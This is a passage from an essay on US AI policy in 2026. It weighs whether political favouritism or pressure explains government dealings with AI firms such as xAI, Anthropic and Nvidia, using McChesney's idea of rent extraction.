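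Favouritism does not explain every decision either. The Pentagon chose xAI while Musk was out of favour with Trump. By November, GSA was again offering Claude at a discount. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive a "MAGA bogeyman", yet he signed the accord at the White House. Either ordinary officials still make many decisions on other grounds, or Trump's hostility towards a company does not last.

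The accord fits both accounts. Basu describes Trump as having "extracted" it from the companies, but one of the companies had drafted it. It gave Trump a public success at a time of alarm about AI safety and the companies terms they could accept.

It is often hard to tell from a payment whether a company is influencing politicians or being pressured by them. The legal scholar Fred McChesney used the term "rent extraction" for politicians obtaining money from companies by threatening to impose costs on them. This is not regulatory capture, though paying for a favourable rule may be. Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom could be either, since the White House asked for the money when Nvidia wanted a decision on chip sales.
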